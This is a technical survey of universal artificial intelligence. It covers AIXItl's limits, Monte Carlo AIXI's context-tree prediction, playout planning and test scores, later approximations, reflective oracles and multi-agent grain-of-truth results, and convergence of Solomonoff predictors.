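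The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* uses a similar difficulty to argue that AIXItl can fail at a trivial game. The game uses a hash function, which scrambles a string and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In each round, the agent sees a 512-bit string and presses button 0 or button 1. It then sees a 256-bit string whose hash is the first string. Pressing 1 always pays a dollar and pressing 0 pays nothing.

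The simplest environment that fits many rounds of this game draws a random short string each time and shows its hash. A candidate can include this environment in its claim only by showing that the latest long string is a hash, but the agent sees the short string only after pressing a button. The candidate can fall back on an environment in which all earlier strings were hashes and the latest one is random. Another environment makes the same exception for the current round but also rewards button 0 in it, and it fits the history equally well. More rounds do not help to decide between the two, so the choice depends on which has the shorter program on the reference machine. The post concludes that AIXItl may keep pressing 0.

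One commenter replied that the hashes are irrelevant to the reward, so AIXItl should do as well as it would if the strings were random noise. The post's author answered that AIXItl treats a string it can't prove to be a hash like one it knows is not a hash, and so acts as if the game had changed.

The post does not prove that AIXItl would press 0 on any particular machine. Reversing the payment usually takes extra bits, so on most machines AIXItl would probably press 1. The argument that its preference for 1 would not grow with experience is more convincing. The problem also disappears for an enormous t, since a candidate with time to compute about 2^256 hashes could find the short string by brute force.

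Another objection is that a real AIXItl would run on a physical computer, so an opponent could measure the heat from running up to 2^l programs for each action and react to it. The theorem does not cover this, because a candidate's expected reward depends only on its actions. In one proposal from the forum discussion *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, the agent's action is a new configuration for its robot body, which runs to completion and then reloads a backup of the original. A defender of the proposal argues that this is still AIXItl, running on a complicated virtual machine, but admits that the agent does not know that the real robot is also running AIXItl.

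Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, objects to AIXItl's limits on program length and computation time. His family of agents, UCAI, has no maximum program length. Instead of a clock, it uses models of computation in which every program stops, such as typed lambda calculi, which can simulate a Turing machine with any given clock. However, he describes AIXItl's limits as limits on the environment. That description fits the mixture that Hutter rejected better than it fits AIXItl, so the comparison has little bearing on the optimality theorem.

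### An approximation of AIXI or the best of its rivals?

AIXItl is the best agent among programs within fixed limits on length l and time t whose claims about their expected reward are valid under AIXI's prior. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposes a different standard, *bounded optimality*, which a program meets if no other program on the same machine does better in its environment. AIXItl does not meet it, because it takes about 2^l × t computing steps but is compared only with programs that take at most t. Hutter would have preferred an agent that takes time t and is at least as intelligent as every program that takes time t, but he suspects that none exists.

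As l, t and l_P grow together, AIXItl approaches AIXI. Hutter notes that, at any given history, some programs with proofs have claims arbitrarily close to the best possible expected reward. These programs run the same kind of search as the limit-computable agent but stop after a fixed time. AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim, and that program's expected reward is at least its claim. So if one action is strictly best, AIXItl takes it once the highest claim exceeds what any other action could achieve. As with the limit-computable agent, there is no signal that this has happened.

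If two actions tie for best, AIXItl's choice may keep changing as its time and length limits grow. Hutter wrote in 2000 and 2007 that a program can approximate AIXI's exact action in the limit, but he did not address ties in those texts. Leike and Hutter later took up this problem.

Increasing l and t without also increasing l_P eventually gives AIXItl no new candidates, because only finitely many proofs have length at most l_P.

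For any fixed limits l, t and l_P, AIXItl is a program, so the adversarial argument also applies to it. The weight of its adversarial environment depends on the length of AIXItl's description, which is about log(l × t × l_P) bits, up to a constant factor. Its loss in this environment, measured by the discounted value, therefore shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/(l × t × l_P), while its computing time per action grows like 2^l.

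### What the limits and the logic fix

The limits and the logic system determine which programs are candidates. A few conventions determine the rest:

- the reference machine that defines ξ
- the horizon
- the way in which bits encode proofs
- the machine that counts computing steps
- the action of a program whose clock has run out
- the rule for ties between claims.

With these in place, AIXItl has exactly one action for every possible history. A computer could work out that action in a known number of steps, although nobody will ever be able to complete the set-up for a useful l_P. AIXItl's policy is definite in the same way as the limit-computable agent's stage-k policy once someone has chosen k.

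AIXItl's behaviour depends on its logic system as well as on l, t and l_P. A stronger system may have short proofs of validity for programs that a weaker one can't prove valid, and AIXItl may then follow one of them. A faulty system can be disastrous because its axioms may imply that a program with inflated claims is a valid approximation. If the proof is short enough, AIXItl will follow that program whenever its claim is the highest. An inconsistent system proves that every program is valid, so with a large enough l_P, AIXItl follows whichever program claims the highest value. Two agents with the same l, t and l_P but different axioms can therefore act differently from the first step.

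## Which policy does Monte Carlo AIXI follow?

Monte Carlo AIXI is a program that learns small games from scratch on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, it predicts with a Bayesian mixture and plans by searching over future actions, but a computer can run both parts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the agent, which remains the best-known implementation of the theory. AIXItl takes too long to set up ever to be run. As its search gets longer, Monte Carlo AIXI converges on the best policy for a small class of worlds, which differs from AIXI's policy.

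### Predicting with context trees

The agent encodes every action, observation and reward as bits and predicts each observation and reward one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are *prediction suffix trees*, which give the probability that the next bit is 1 based on the most recent bits. A tree with a single leaf always gives the same probability. A tree that splits once gives one probability after a 0 and another after a 1. Deeper trees use more of the recent bits, up to a maximum depth.

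Simple trees get more weight. A tree's code has a 1 for every node that splits and a 0 for every leaf, except leaves at the maximum depth, which cannot split. A tree with an n-bit code has weight 2^(−n). With a maximum depth of 2, there are five trees. The single leaf has code 0 and weight 1/2, and the other four have codes 100, 101, 110 and 111 and weight 1/8 each. AIXI weights an environment by its shortest program, but here the weight depends only on the shape of the tree.

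After a zeros and b ones, each leaf assigns probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) to the next bit being a 1. A new leaf starts at 1/2 and moves to 3/4 after a single 1, then to 5/6 and 7/8 after a second and third.

Suppose an agent chooses between two levers and uses trees with a maximum depth of 1. The action bit is 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, and the percept is a single reward bit. The bit before each reward is the action, so one tree ignores the lever and the other has a separate reward probability for each lever. The agent has pulled each lever three times, and the left one always gave a reward while the right one never did.

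| Tree | Weight before | Probability of the six rewards | Weight after | Chance that left pays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lever | 1/2 | 5/1024 | 1/21 | 1/2 |
| Separates the levers | 1/2 | 5/16 × 5/16 = 25/256 | 20/21 | 7/8 |

Under the mixture, the left lever therefore pays with probability 1/21 × 1/2 + 20/21 × 7/8 = 6/7, and the right lever with probability 1/7.

Listing the trees quickly becomes impractical as depth grows, since there are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. *Context-tree weighting*, a data-compression algorithm that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the same sum without listing them. It keeps counts at every node of one full tree and works upwards from the leaves. A node's probability is half the probability given by its own counts plus half the product of its two children's probabilities. In the example,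 the root gets 1/2 × 5/1024 + 1/2 × 25/256 = 105/2048, which is the mixture's probability for the six rewards. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so a tree of depth 96 needs only 97 updates per bit.

In the experiments, each bit of the percept has its own set of trees. An earlier, shorter conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), used a single set for all bits. The newer version did as well or slightly better.

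### Planning by sampled playouts

Exhaustive planning is out of reach even with this simpler mixture. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, one step takes 26 bits, so planning four steps ahead would mean comparing 2^104 futures, or about 10^31. The agent instead samples futures one at a time, in what are called *playouts*, and stores the results in a search tree:

1. Starting from the current history, it picks actions by a fixed rule and draws percepts from the mixture until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
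2. It adds this history to the tree.
3. It continues with random actions up to the horizon, still drawing percepts from the mixture.
4. It updates the average reward at every node it passed.

During a playout, the agent updates the mixture on the imagined percepts as if they were real, and undoes these updates afterwards. An action can therefore look good because of what it would reveal, if the agent can use the information before the horizon.

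The rule in step 1 balances trying actions against exploiting the best one so far. An untried action goes first. After that, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

(average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C × √(ln(visits to this history) / (visits to this action)).

Suppose the horizon is four steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 90 playouts have tried the left lever and 10 the right. The average total reward is 2.8 for the left lever and 1.2 for the right, or 0.7 and 0.3 after dividing by the maximum total of 4. With C = 1, the scores are 0.7 + 0.23 = 0.93 for the left and 0.3 + 0.68 = 0.98 for the right, so the next playout tries the right lever. With C = 0.5, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64, so it tries the left. A larger C makes the search broader and shallower. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

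While it is learning, the agent takes a random action instead of the one its search selects with a probability that starts near 1 and shrinks over time. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI wouldn't need this rule, because exploring is worthwhile when the horizon is long enough, but they say planning that far ahead is infeasible for their agent.

### Scores on small problems

The agent began every test without knowing the rules. Veness and colleagues let it explore, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The last column shows the score with a simpler planner, which averages random playouts for each first action and builds no tree.

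| Problem | Task | Steps of experience | Playouts per action | Score | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find the right cell of four, with no clues | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese when many places look alike | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
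| 4 × 4 grid | Find a corner, with no clues | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit a flaw in the opponent's play | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these as the resources needed for near-optimal play. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. An agent that plays scissors in the random rounds loses to rock a third of the time, and it can then win the next round for certain with paper. The random rounds average zero, and a certain win follows every three of them on average, so the optimum is 1/4 per round. Monte Carlo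 AIXI's score matches this.

In most of the problems, the simpler planner does about as well, which suggests that these problems mainly test learning. The extended tiger problem is an exception because standing up is only worthwhile if the agent then opens the correct door. A planner that simulates random actions after standing up overestimates how often it will meet the tiger. The simpler planner's score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per step that an agent would get by listening forever.

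Veness and colleagues also compared their agent with two others. U-Tree splits its set of states when a statistical test suggests that doing so will help predict reward, and Active-LZ builds on a data compression method. Monte Carlo AIXI matched or beat both on every problem they tried. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not run tic-tac-toe at all because it has to go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests became too slow for long runs. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own, and the comparison with U-Tree depends on the quality of that version.

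The Pacman test was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states and an unknown optimum. The agent saw only nearby walls and had rough clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more playouts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its 96-bit context covered fewer than four steps of the game, which may partly explain these failures.

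### What more search can and cannot fix

The number of playouts limits only the planning. As it grows, for a suitable C, the estimated value of every action converges to its true value under the mixture, up to the horizon, and the probability of choosing a worse action falls to zero. The random moves in step 3 stop mattering because the search tree eventually covers every future up to the horizon. If two actions tie, chance may still decide between them.

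This limiting policy is computable, unlike AIXI's. The mixture's probabilities are exactly computable fractions and the horizon is finite, so a program with enough time could calculate every value and even detect ties. The adversarial argument does not contradict this, because it needs a mixture that includes an environment that simulates the agent, and the context trees describe only environments with a short memory.

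Suppose that the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, that the rule never changes, and that the trees are deep enough to express it. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the average squared error in the agent's value estimates shrinks roughly like (log b)/b over a lifetime of b steps. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that this last argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem it relies on covers countable mixtures, while the trees' leaves average over a continuum of probabilities.

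Most computable worlds are outside this class. One example is a world that outputs the binary Champernowne sequence, which is the numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on written without gaps. A very short program prints it, so Solomonoff's prior soon predicts it almost perfectly. But in the long run, every block of digits is followed equally often by a 0 and by a 1, so a context tree of any fixed depth that sees only the digits ends up giving each a probability close to 1/2. More data would not fix this, and more playouts would only help the agent find the best action under the wrong model.

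A greater tree depth covers more possible environments, but each tree still uses only a fixed number of recent bits. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### What the settings determine

Monte Carlo AIXI has two definite policies, the one the program follows and the one it approaches as the number of playouts grows. The depth and the way percepts are written as bits determine the mixture exactly. A depth of 96 bits covers 24 steps in the 4 × 4 grid but fewer than four in Pacman, so the agent's memory is much longer in the grid. The mixture and the horizon together determine the best actions, and therefore the limiting policy, except when actions tie.

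The horizon changes more than the precision of the plan. It moves with the agent, so the agent ignores a reward just beyond it now and counts that reward in full one step later. In the earlier button example, the agent can press only once and gets a reward of 1 − 1/t for pressing at step t. With a four-step horizon, it always plans to press at the last step it can see, so it never presses and gets no reward, even if it knows the rule perfectly and searches exhaustively.

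Before the search reaches the limit, the program's action at a history depends on the number of playouts, the constant C and the random seed. These determine one action for every history, but if the seed isn't fixed, the other settings give only a probability for each action. Veness and colleagues write the search as a loop that runs until time is up, so the same settings can produce a different action on a faster computer. The agent can also keep part of its search tree from one step to the next, and its choice then depends on earlier searches as well as on the history.

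### Successors

Most later work tried to enlarge the model class. According to a survey in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), four papers published between 2012 and 2014 extended the mixture to larger classes of history-based models. In 2022, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng went further with an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its trees can branch on the answers to logical questions about the history instead of on recent bits, an idea that Veness and colleagues had suggested. In Pacman, one such question might be whether a ghost has appeared since the last power pill. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) explains how this lets a designer build in background knowledge. The agent can then handle worlds in which the distant past matters, if someone supplies the right questions.

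Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its questions at the start and keeps them. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection* calls it the best approximation of AIXI so far but identifies the fixed selection as its weakness, and extends the agent so that people can add new knowledge while it is running. The limiting policy is then harder to determine, because it depends on what people will add later.

Another line of work tries to remove the search. Veness and colleagues had already trained a context tree to predict the actions their own search would choose, and replacing random moves with these predictions improved play in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, goes further. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning entirely with a model of the agent's own future actions. The agent picks the action that looks best, assuming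 it will then act as the model predicts.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from a small fixed rate of random exploration. With a horizon of ten steps, the total for step 90 is known only after step 99. AIQI therefore adds these totals to its record at intervals at least as long as the horizon, and runs several predictors with staggered intervals so that one is always up to date.

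Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε > 0, AIQI's value with suitable settings eventually stays within ε of the best possible in the true environment. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for all computable environments when ε is below 1/4. But the proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on AIQI itself. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a special kind of oracle, so the agent in the theorem is not a program. Their experiments used a computable approximation, which the theorem does not cover.

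One could also train a neural network to imitate the mixture and plan with that. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks what would then remain of the guarantees. Training checks the network only in situations that come up in the training data, and a planner is drawn to branches where the network is too optimistic. For rewards that total between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's value by

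δ + √(ln 2 × c × η / 2).

Here η is the network's excess prediction loss in bits per episode, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a branch that is more than c times as common under the policy as in the training data. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most about 0.08. If the values of two actions differ by less than the network's errors in them, those errors can reverse the choice. Monte Carlo AIXI avoids this problem because it computes its smaller mixture exactly.

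### Does universal intelligence improve continuously?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. This average is essentially the agent's value under the universal mixture, measured from the start of its interaction, so AIXI has the highest possible score. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, argue that the score is continuous and in principle improves with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. Catt had predicted more boldly, in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that steadily improving approximations of AIXI would eventually lead to practical general AI.

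The score has no gaps, because an agent can get any score between those of two policies by tossing a suitably biased coin at the start to choose which one to follow. Genewein and colleagues support the claim about computing power by pointing to algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve as they run.

Such algorithms exist. One keeps raising a lower bound on the score of every finite table of actions and always uses the table with the highest bound. The highest bound never falls and converges to AIXI's score, but the true score of the table in use can fall along the way. Suppose one table has a bound of 0.60 and a true score of 0.80, and another has a bound of 0.61 and a true score of 0.65. The algorithm switches from the first table to the second, and the true score drops by 0.15.

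Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make linear gains, and they cite Monte Carlo AIXI as a more sophisticated alternative. But if only the number of playouts grows, Monte Carlo AIXI's score levels off below AIXI's, because its policy converges to a computable one and the adversarial argument applies to that policy. For it to keep approaching AIXI, its model class and horizon would have to grow too, and the model class would eventually have to include every computable environment.

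Genewein and colleagues add that progress on particular tasks may be uneven even if the overall score rises smoothly. They also concede that the theory of universal AI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, which counts against Catt's prediction that better approximations of AIXI would lead progress in AI.

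## Can an exactly optimal policy be limit computable?

An exactly optimal policy can be limit computable if the agent considers a different set of environments from AIXI's. In the known construction, every environment is a program that can consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs with access to the same device. The agent's best policy is then also such a program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced these oracles in *Reflective Oracles* to give game theory a foundation in which players are ordinary parts of the world. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can approach a reflective oracle in the limit. Whether AIXI itself has a limit-computable optimal policy under the recursive value remains open.

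### An oracle for questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues start from matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, both run forever. Giving both programs a halting oracle does not help.

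A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a fraction p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias. It draws a new random answer for each query, so a program cannot find out the next one beforehand.

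Now take a program that asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q:

| Oracle answers 1 with probability | Program outputs 1 with probability | Answer required by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always 0 |
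| 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always 1 |
| 0 | 1 | always 1 |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with 1 with probability 0.5. If the query's threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

### Finding a reflective oracle by search

Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the proof does not show how to find one. They also gave a method for finite sets of queries whose programs consult the oracle only about queries in the same set. The method turns the queries into a game and takes the answers from a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player gains by changing only their own. For the contrary program above, the game has three players.

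Leike and colleagues search for answers to all queries at once. They list every possible query in order. A level-k table gives the probability of the answer 1 for each of the first k queries, as a multiple of 2^(−k). The search starts with a level-1 table and then repeats two steps:

1. Look for a table at the next level, k + 1, that changes no earlier entry by more than 2^(−k−1) and passes a test.
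2. If there is none, go back and try another table at the previous level.

The test runs each program in the listed queries for as many steps as the table's level, taking the oracle's answers from the table. A program that runs out of time, or asks something not yet in the table, counts as giving no output. The test therefore yields lower bounds on the probabilities of the outputs 1 and 0, and it rejects the table if these bounds contradict one of the table's entries. Suppose the entry for the contrary program is 3/4. At a high enough level, the lower bound on its probability of outputting 0 is slightly less than 3/4 but more than 1/2. The oracle should then always answer 0, so the test rejects the table.

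The search never ends, but the table at each level eventually stops changing. Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives tables that pass every test, so an infinite path exists. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search can change its table there only finitely often. The final tables converge to a reflective oracle.

Level 3 has 9³ = 729 possible tables, and level 10 has about 10^30. The search never needs to return to a table it has ruled out, so a program can compute in advance an upper bound on the number of revisions, as with the ε-optimal agent. The program cannot compute when the last revision will happen. If it could, the oracle would be computable, and the contrary program could compute the oracle's bias itself and do the opposite with certainty.

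The same contradiction shows that this oracle cannot replace a halting oracle. If it could, a program using it could compute any limit-computable function, including the oracle's own bias. Suppose a program outputs 1 if program n stops and otherwise outputs nothing. The oracle must answer 1 if n stops, but it may give any answer if n runs forever, so an answer of 1 doesn't show that n stops.

### One query settles a tie

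Suppose that an agent chooses between two levers, and that a program with access to the oracle can compute both values to any accuracy. Fallenstein and colleagues' method uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of left − value of right + 1)/2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and pulls the left lever if the answer is 1. If the left lever's value is 0.6 and the right lever's is 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the agent always pulls the left lever. If both values are 0.5, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either lever is optimal. With more levers, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

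Breaking ties by a fixed order of preference moves the policy up one level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Here the agent never has to find out whether two values are equal. A simpler rule would shift probability smoothly from one lever to the other as the difference between their estimated values grows. The agent's probabilities would also converge under that rule, but it would sometimes pull the worse lever when the difference is small. The oracle's answer is certain whenever the values differ, however small the difference.

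At stage k, an approximating agent looks up its query in the current table and tosses a coin with the bias given there. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a stochastic anytime algorithm in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The agent could also do without the coin. It can use a fixed level at which the table includes the query and the entries are multiples of 1/4 or of a smaller fraction. Once the search settles on its final table at that level, the query's entry is at least 3/4 if the left lever is better and at most 1/4 if it is worse. An agent that pulls left whenever this entry is at least 1/2 is exactly optimal, deterministic and limit computable. But Leike and colleagues point out that programs with access to the oracle typically cannot compute a deterministic optimal policy. The agent reasons about these programs, and they can compute an optimal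 policy if it is allowed to randomise.

### A set of hypotheses that contains the agent

The agent's hypotheses are all programs that can toss coins, consult the oracle and output the next percept. Some of them may run forever, and the oracle fills in the missing probability. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 4/7, outputs 1 with probability 1/7 and otherwise runs forever, like the toy predictor after 01. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 1/7 and 0 for thresholds above 3/7. A program can find the point where the answers switch by trying one threshold after another, and this point serves as the completed probability of a 1.

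Every hypothesis therefore becomes a proper measure, and the recursive and iterative values agree. Leike and colleagues allow random answers anywhere between 1/7 and 3/7 and average over the points where such a search can end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) requires a single switching point, which lets the construction extend to more than two symbols.

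The mixture of all these hypotheses is itself one of them. To update its weights, the mixture program divides by its own probability of the percepts so far, which it gets by querying the oracle about itself on shorter histories, so the calculation is not circular. The best policy for the mixture needs only one more query per comparison, so it is also a program with access to the oracle.

Putnam's argument does not rule out such a mixture. The argument would use a program that asks whether the mixture gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2 of being a 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Because this program is one of the hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts must converge to the program's actual probabilities. A forecast above or below 1/2 would be wrong by more than 1/2, because the program would then be certain to output the less likely symbol. So from some point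 on the forecast must be exactly 1/2, and the program's output approaches a sequence of fair coin tosses, which no predictor could forecast better. Sterkenburg observes that Putnam's argument still holds when an oracle is added, but this applies to oracles that always give the same answer to the same query.

This set and AIXI's both contain every computable measure, but a program in the reflective set has to generate the next percept directly. AIXI's set also includes environments for which a program can approximate from below only the probability of a whole string. The universal mixture ξ is one of them, so the construction does not show that AIXI's own policy is limit computable. Repeating the search over programs that also have a halting oracle would cover ξ, but the search would then need a halting oracle too. Its limit would only be Δ3, the upper bound that Leike and Hutter had already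 proved.

### Playing against agents of the same kind

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if each gives some prior probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It often fails, for example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma once the agents' lists include the policy that copies the opponent's last move. The reflective set satisfies the condition because the other players' best policies are programs with access to the same oracle.

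Leike and colleagues prove two results about computable environments with several agents. If every agent knows the environment and the others' policies, some limit-computable policies are exactly optimal against one another, even at histories that never occur. If the agents have to learn the environment, they can use *Thompson sampling*, in which each agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while and then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response then tends to 1 over time.

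Agents that simply maximise expected value under their priors may fail to learn. In an example from the same paper, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Both habits earn some reward, so by Leike's result each agent can have a prior that makes every deviation look disastrous. With such priors, neither agent ever deviates, although the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first.

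Leike and colleagues also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies directly if the game is known. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, corrects this claim and supplies the missing proof. In matching pennies with strong discounting, the players end up choosing heads and tails almost evenly, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that this cannot happen if small random amounts are added to the payoffs. Exact ties would then have probability zero, so rational players would not randomise, and a player who could predict the other would exploit that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* avoids this result because the set contains only countably many programs and so cannot cover all real-valued payoffs. The oracle also fills in the missing probability for programs that run forever, which can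 make two values exactly equal.

### Many oracles, many policies

More than one reflective oracle can satisfy the definition. Suppose that two agents each go left or right, and each gets 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise. If the second agent goes left with probability b, the first agent's values are b for left and 1 − b for right, so it asks the oracle whether b is greater than 1/2. The second agent asks the same about the first. The oracle's answers can be consistent in three ways: both agents always go left, both always go right, or each tosses a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play that equilibrium.

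The search converges to one of these oracles, and which one depends on the order of the queries and the order in which the search tries tables. If the first agent's query is at the top of the list, both agents end up going right when the search tries low probabilities first, and left when it tries high probabilities first. So even with a fixed prior, "the limit-computable optimal policy" is an incomplete description unless both orders are also specified.

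The choice of oracle also affects a lone agent that faces no tie. In the example with the missing 2/7, the completed probability of a 0 can be anything from 4/7 to 6/7. If a bet on a 0 is worth taking only when the probability of a 0 is above 3/4, the agent would accept the bet with some oracles and refuse it with others.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that for any probability measure over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Such an oracle can be built by taking a program that never outputs anything and assigning its output probabilities to match the measure. Some reflective oracles therefore solve the halting problem, but those oracles are not limit computable. Every reflective oracle gives access to all computable measures, and the paper leaves open whether they all share any others.

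The theorems about several agents assume that they all use the same oracle. In the left-right game, if one agent's oracle predicts that both will go left and the other's predicts that both will go right, they miss each other every time, although each plays a best response to its own oracle's predictions. According to the 2025 paper, this assumption is hard to justify for people but may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. For agents that approximate an oracle by search, a commitment that others can rely on would have to specify the search as well as the prior.

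### Agents that predict themselves

Sharing an oracle is easier to justify for a single agent that uses it to predict both the world and its own actions. Self-AIXI must consider its own policy possible when it predicts its actions. Self-AIXI's inventors assumed this without constructing a suitable set of policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set.

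This does not prove that Self-AIXI becomes optimal. The existing convergence argument also requires the agent to behave reasonably at histories it does not reach, and nobody has shown that it does so for any particular sets of policies and environments. The vault from the AIXItl example shows why such a condition matters. Over ten steps, resting throughout gives a total of 1, and two pulls in a row at the start give 8. Suppose the agent's model of itself assigns a small probability s to pulling again after one pull, and the remaining probability to resting from then on. The first pull is then worth 8s + 0.9(1 − s), which is less than 1 if s is below about 1.4 per cent. The agent rests, so it never reaches the history where it would discover that it does pull again.

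Wyeth and Hutter also examined what happens if an agent predicts its own actions without a reflective oracle. Their *joint AIXI* uses a single universal prior for the whole history of actions and percepts. In the simplest test, the reward equals the action, which is 0 or 1. For some uncomputable action sequences, the prior never fully learns this rule and gives the correct reward a probability clearly below 1 at infinitely many steps. With Solomonoff's normalisation, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. An adversary chooses the actions in the negative result, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself.

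*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents have a prior over entire universes that include the agent, and they treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. If each agent reasoned only about the effects of its own action, both would defect.

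A simplicity prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents. If an agent's program takes 100 bits, the description of a universe with two copies has to specify that program only once. It is about 100 bits shorter than the description of a universe with two unrelated agents whose programs are also 100 bits each, so the prior gives the universe with copies about 2^100 times as much weight. The paper proves that such agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

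## Do two approximations of the same ideal end up agreeing?

Two exact Solomonoff predictors almost surely end up making the same forecasts, even if they use different reference machines. Exact AIXI agents may never come to act alike, because each sees only the consequences of its own actions. Computable approximations can disagree forever, even about a sequence they only observe.

### Two predictors that watch the same sequence

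Suppose two predictors see the same sequence. We can measure their disagreement at each step by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the second predictor gives positive probability to every event that the first does, then the first gives probability 1 to this disagreement shrinking to zero.

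Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this theorem to pairs of Solomonoff priors, which he assumes to be normalised. His argument relies on each prior being at least a positive constant times any other. This holds for the unnormalised priors, but normalising multiplies each string's probability by a factor that depends on the string, so such a constant may not exist for the normalised ones. It is safer to compare both priors with the true source. If a computable measure μ generates the sequence, both priors dominate μ, so with probability 1 both sets of forecasts converge to those of μ, and therefore to each other.

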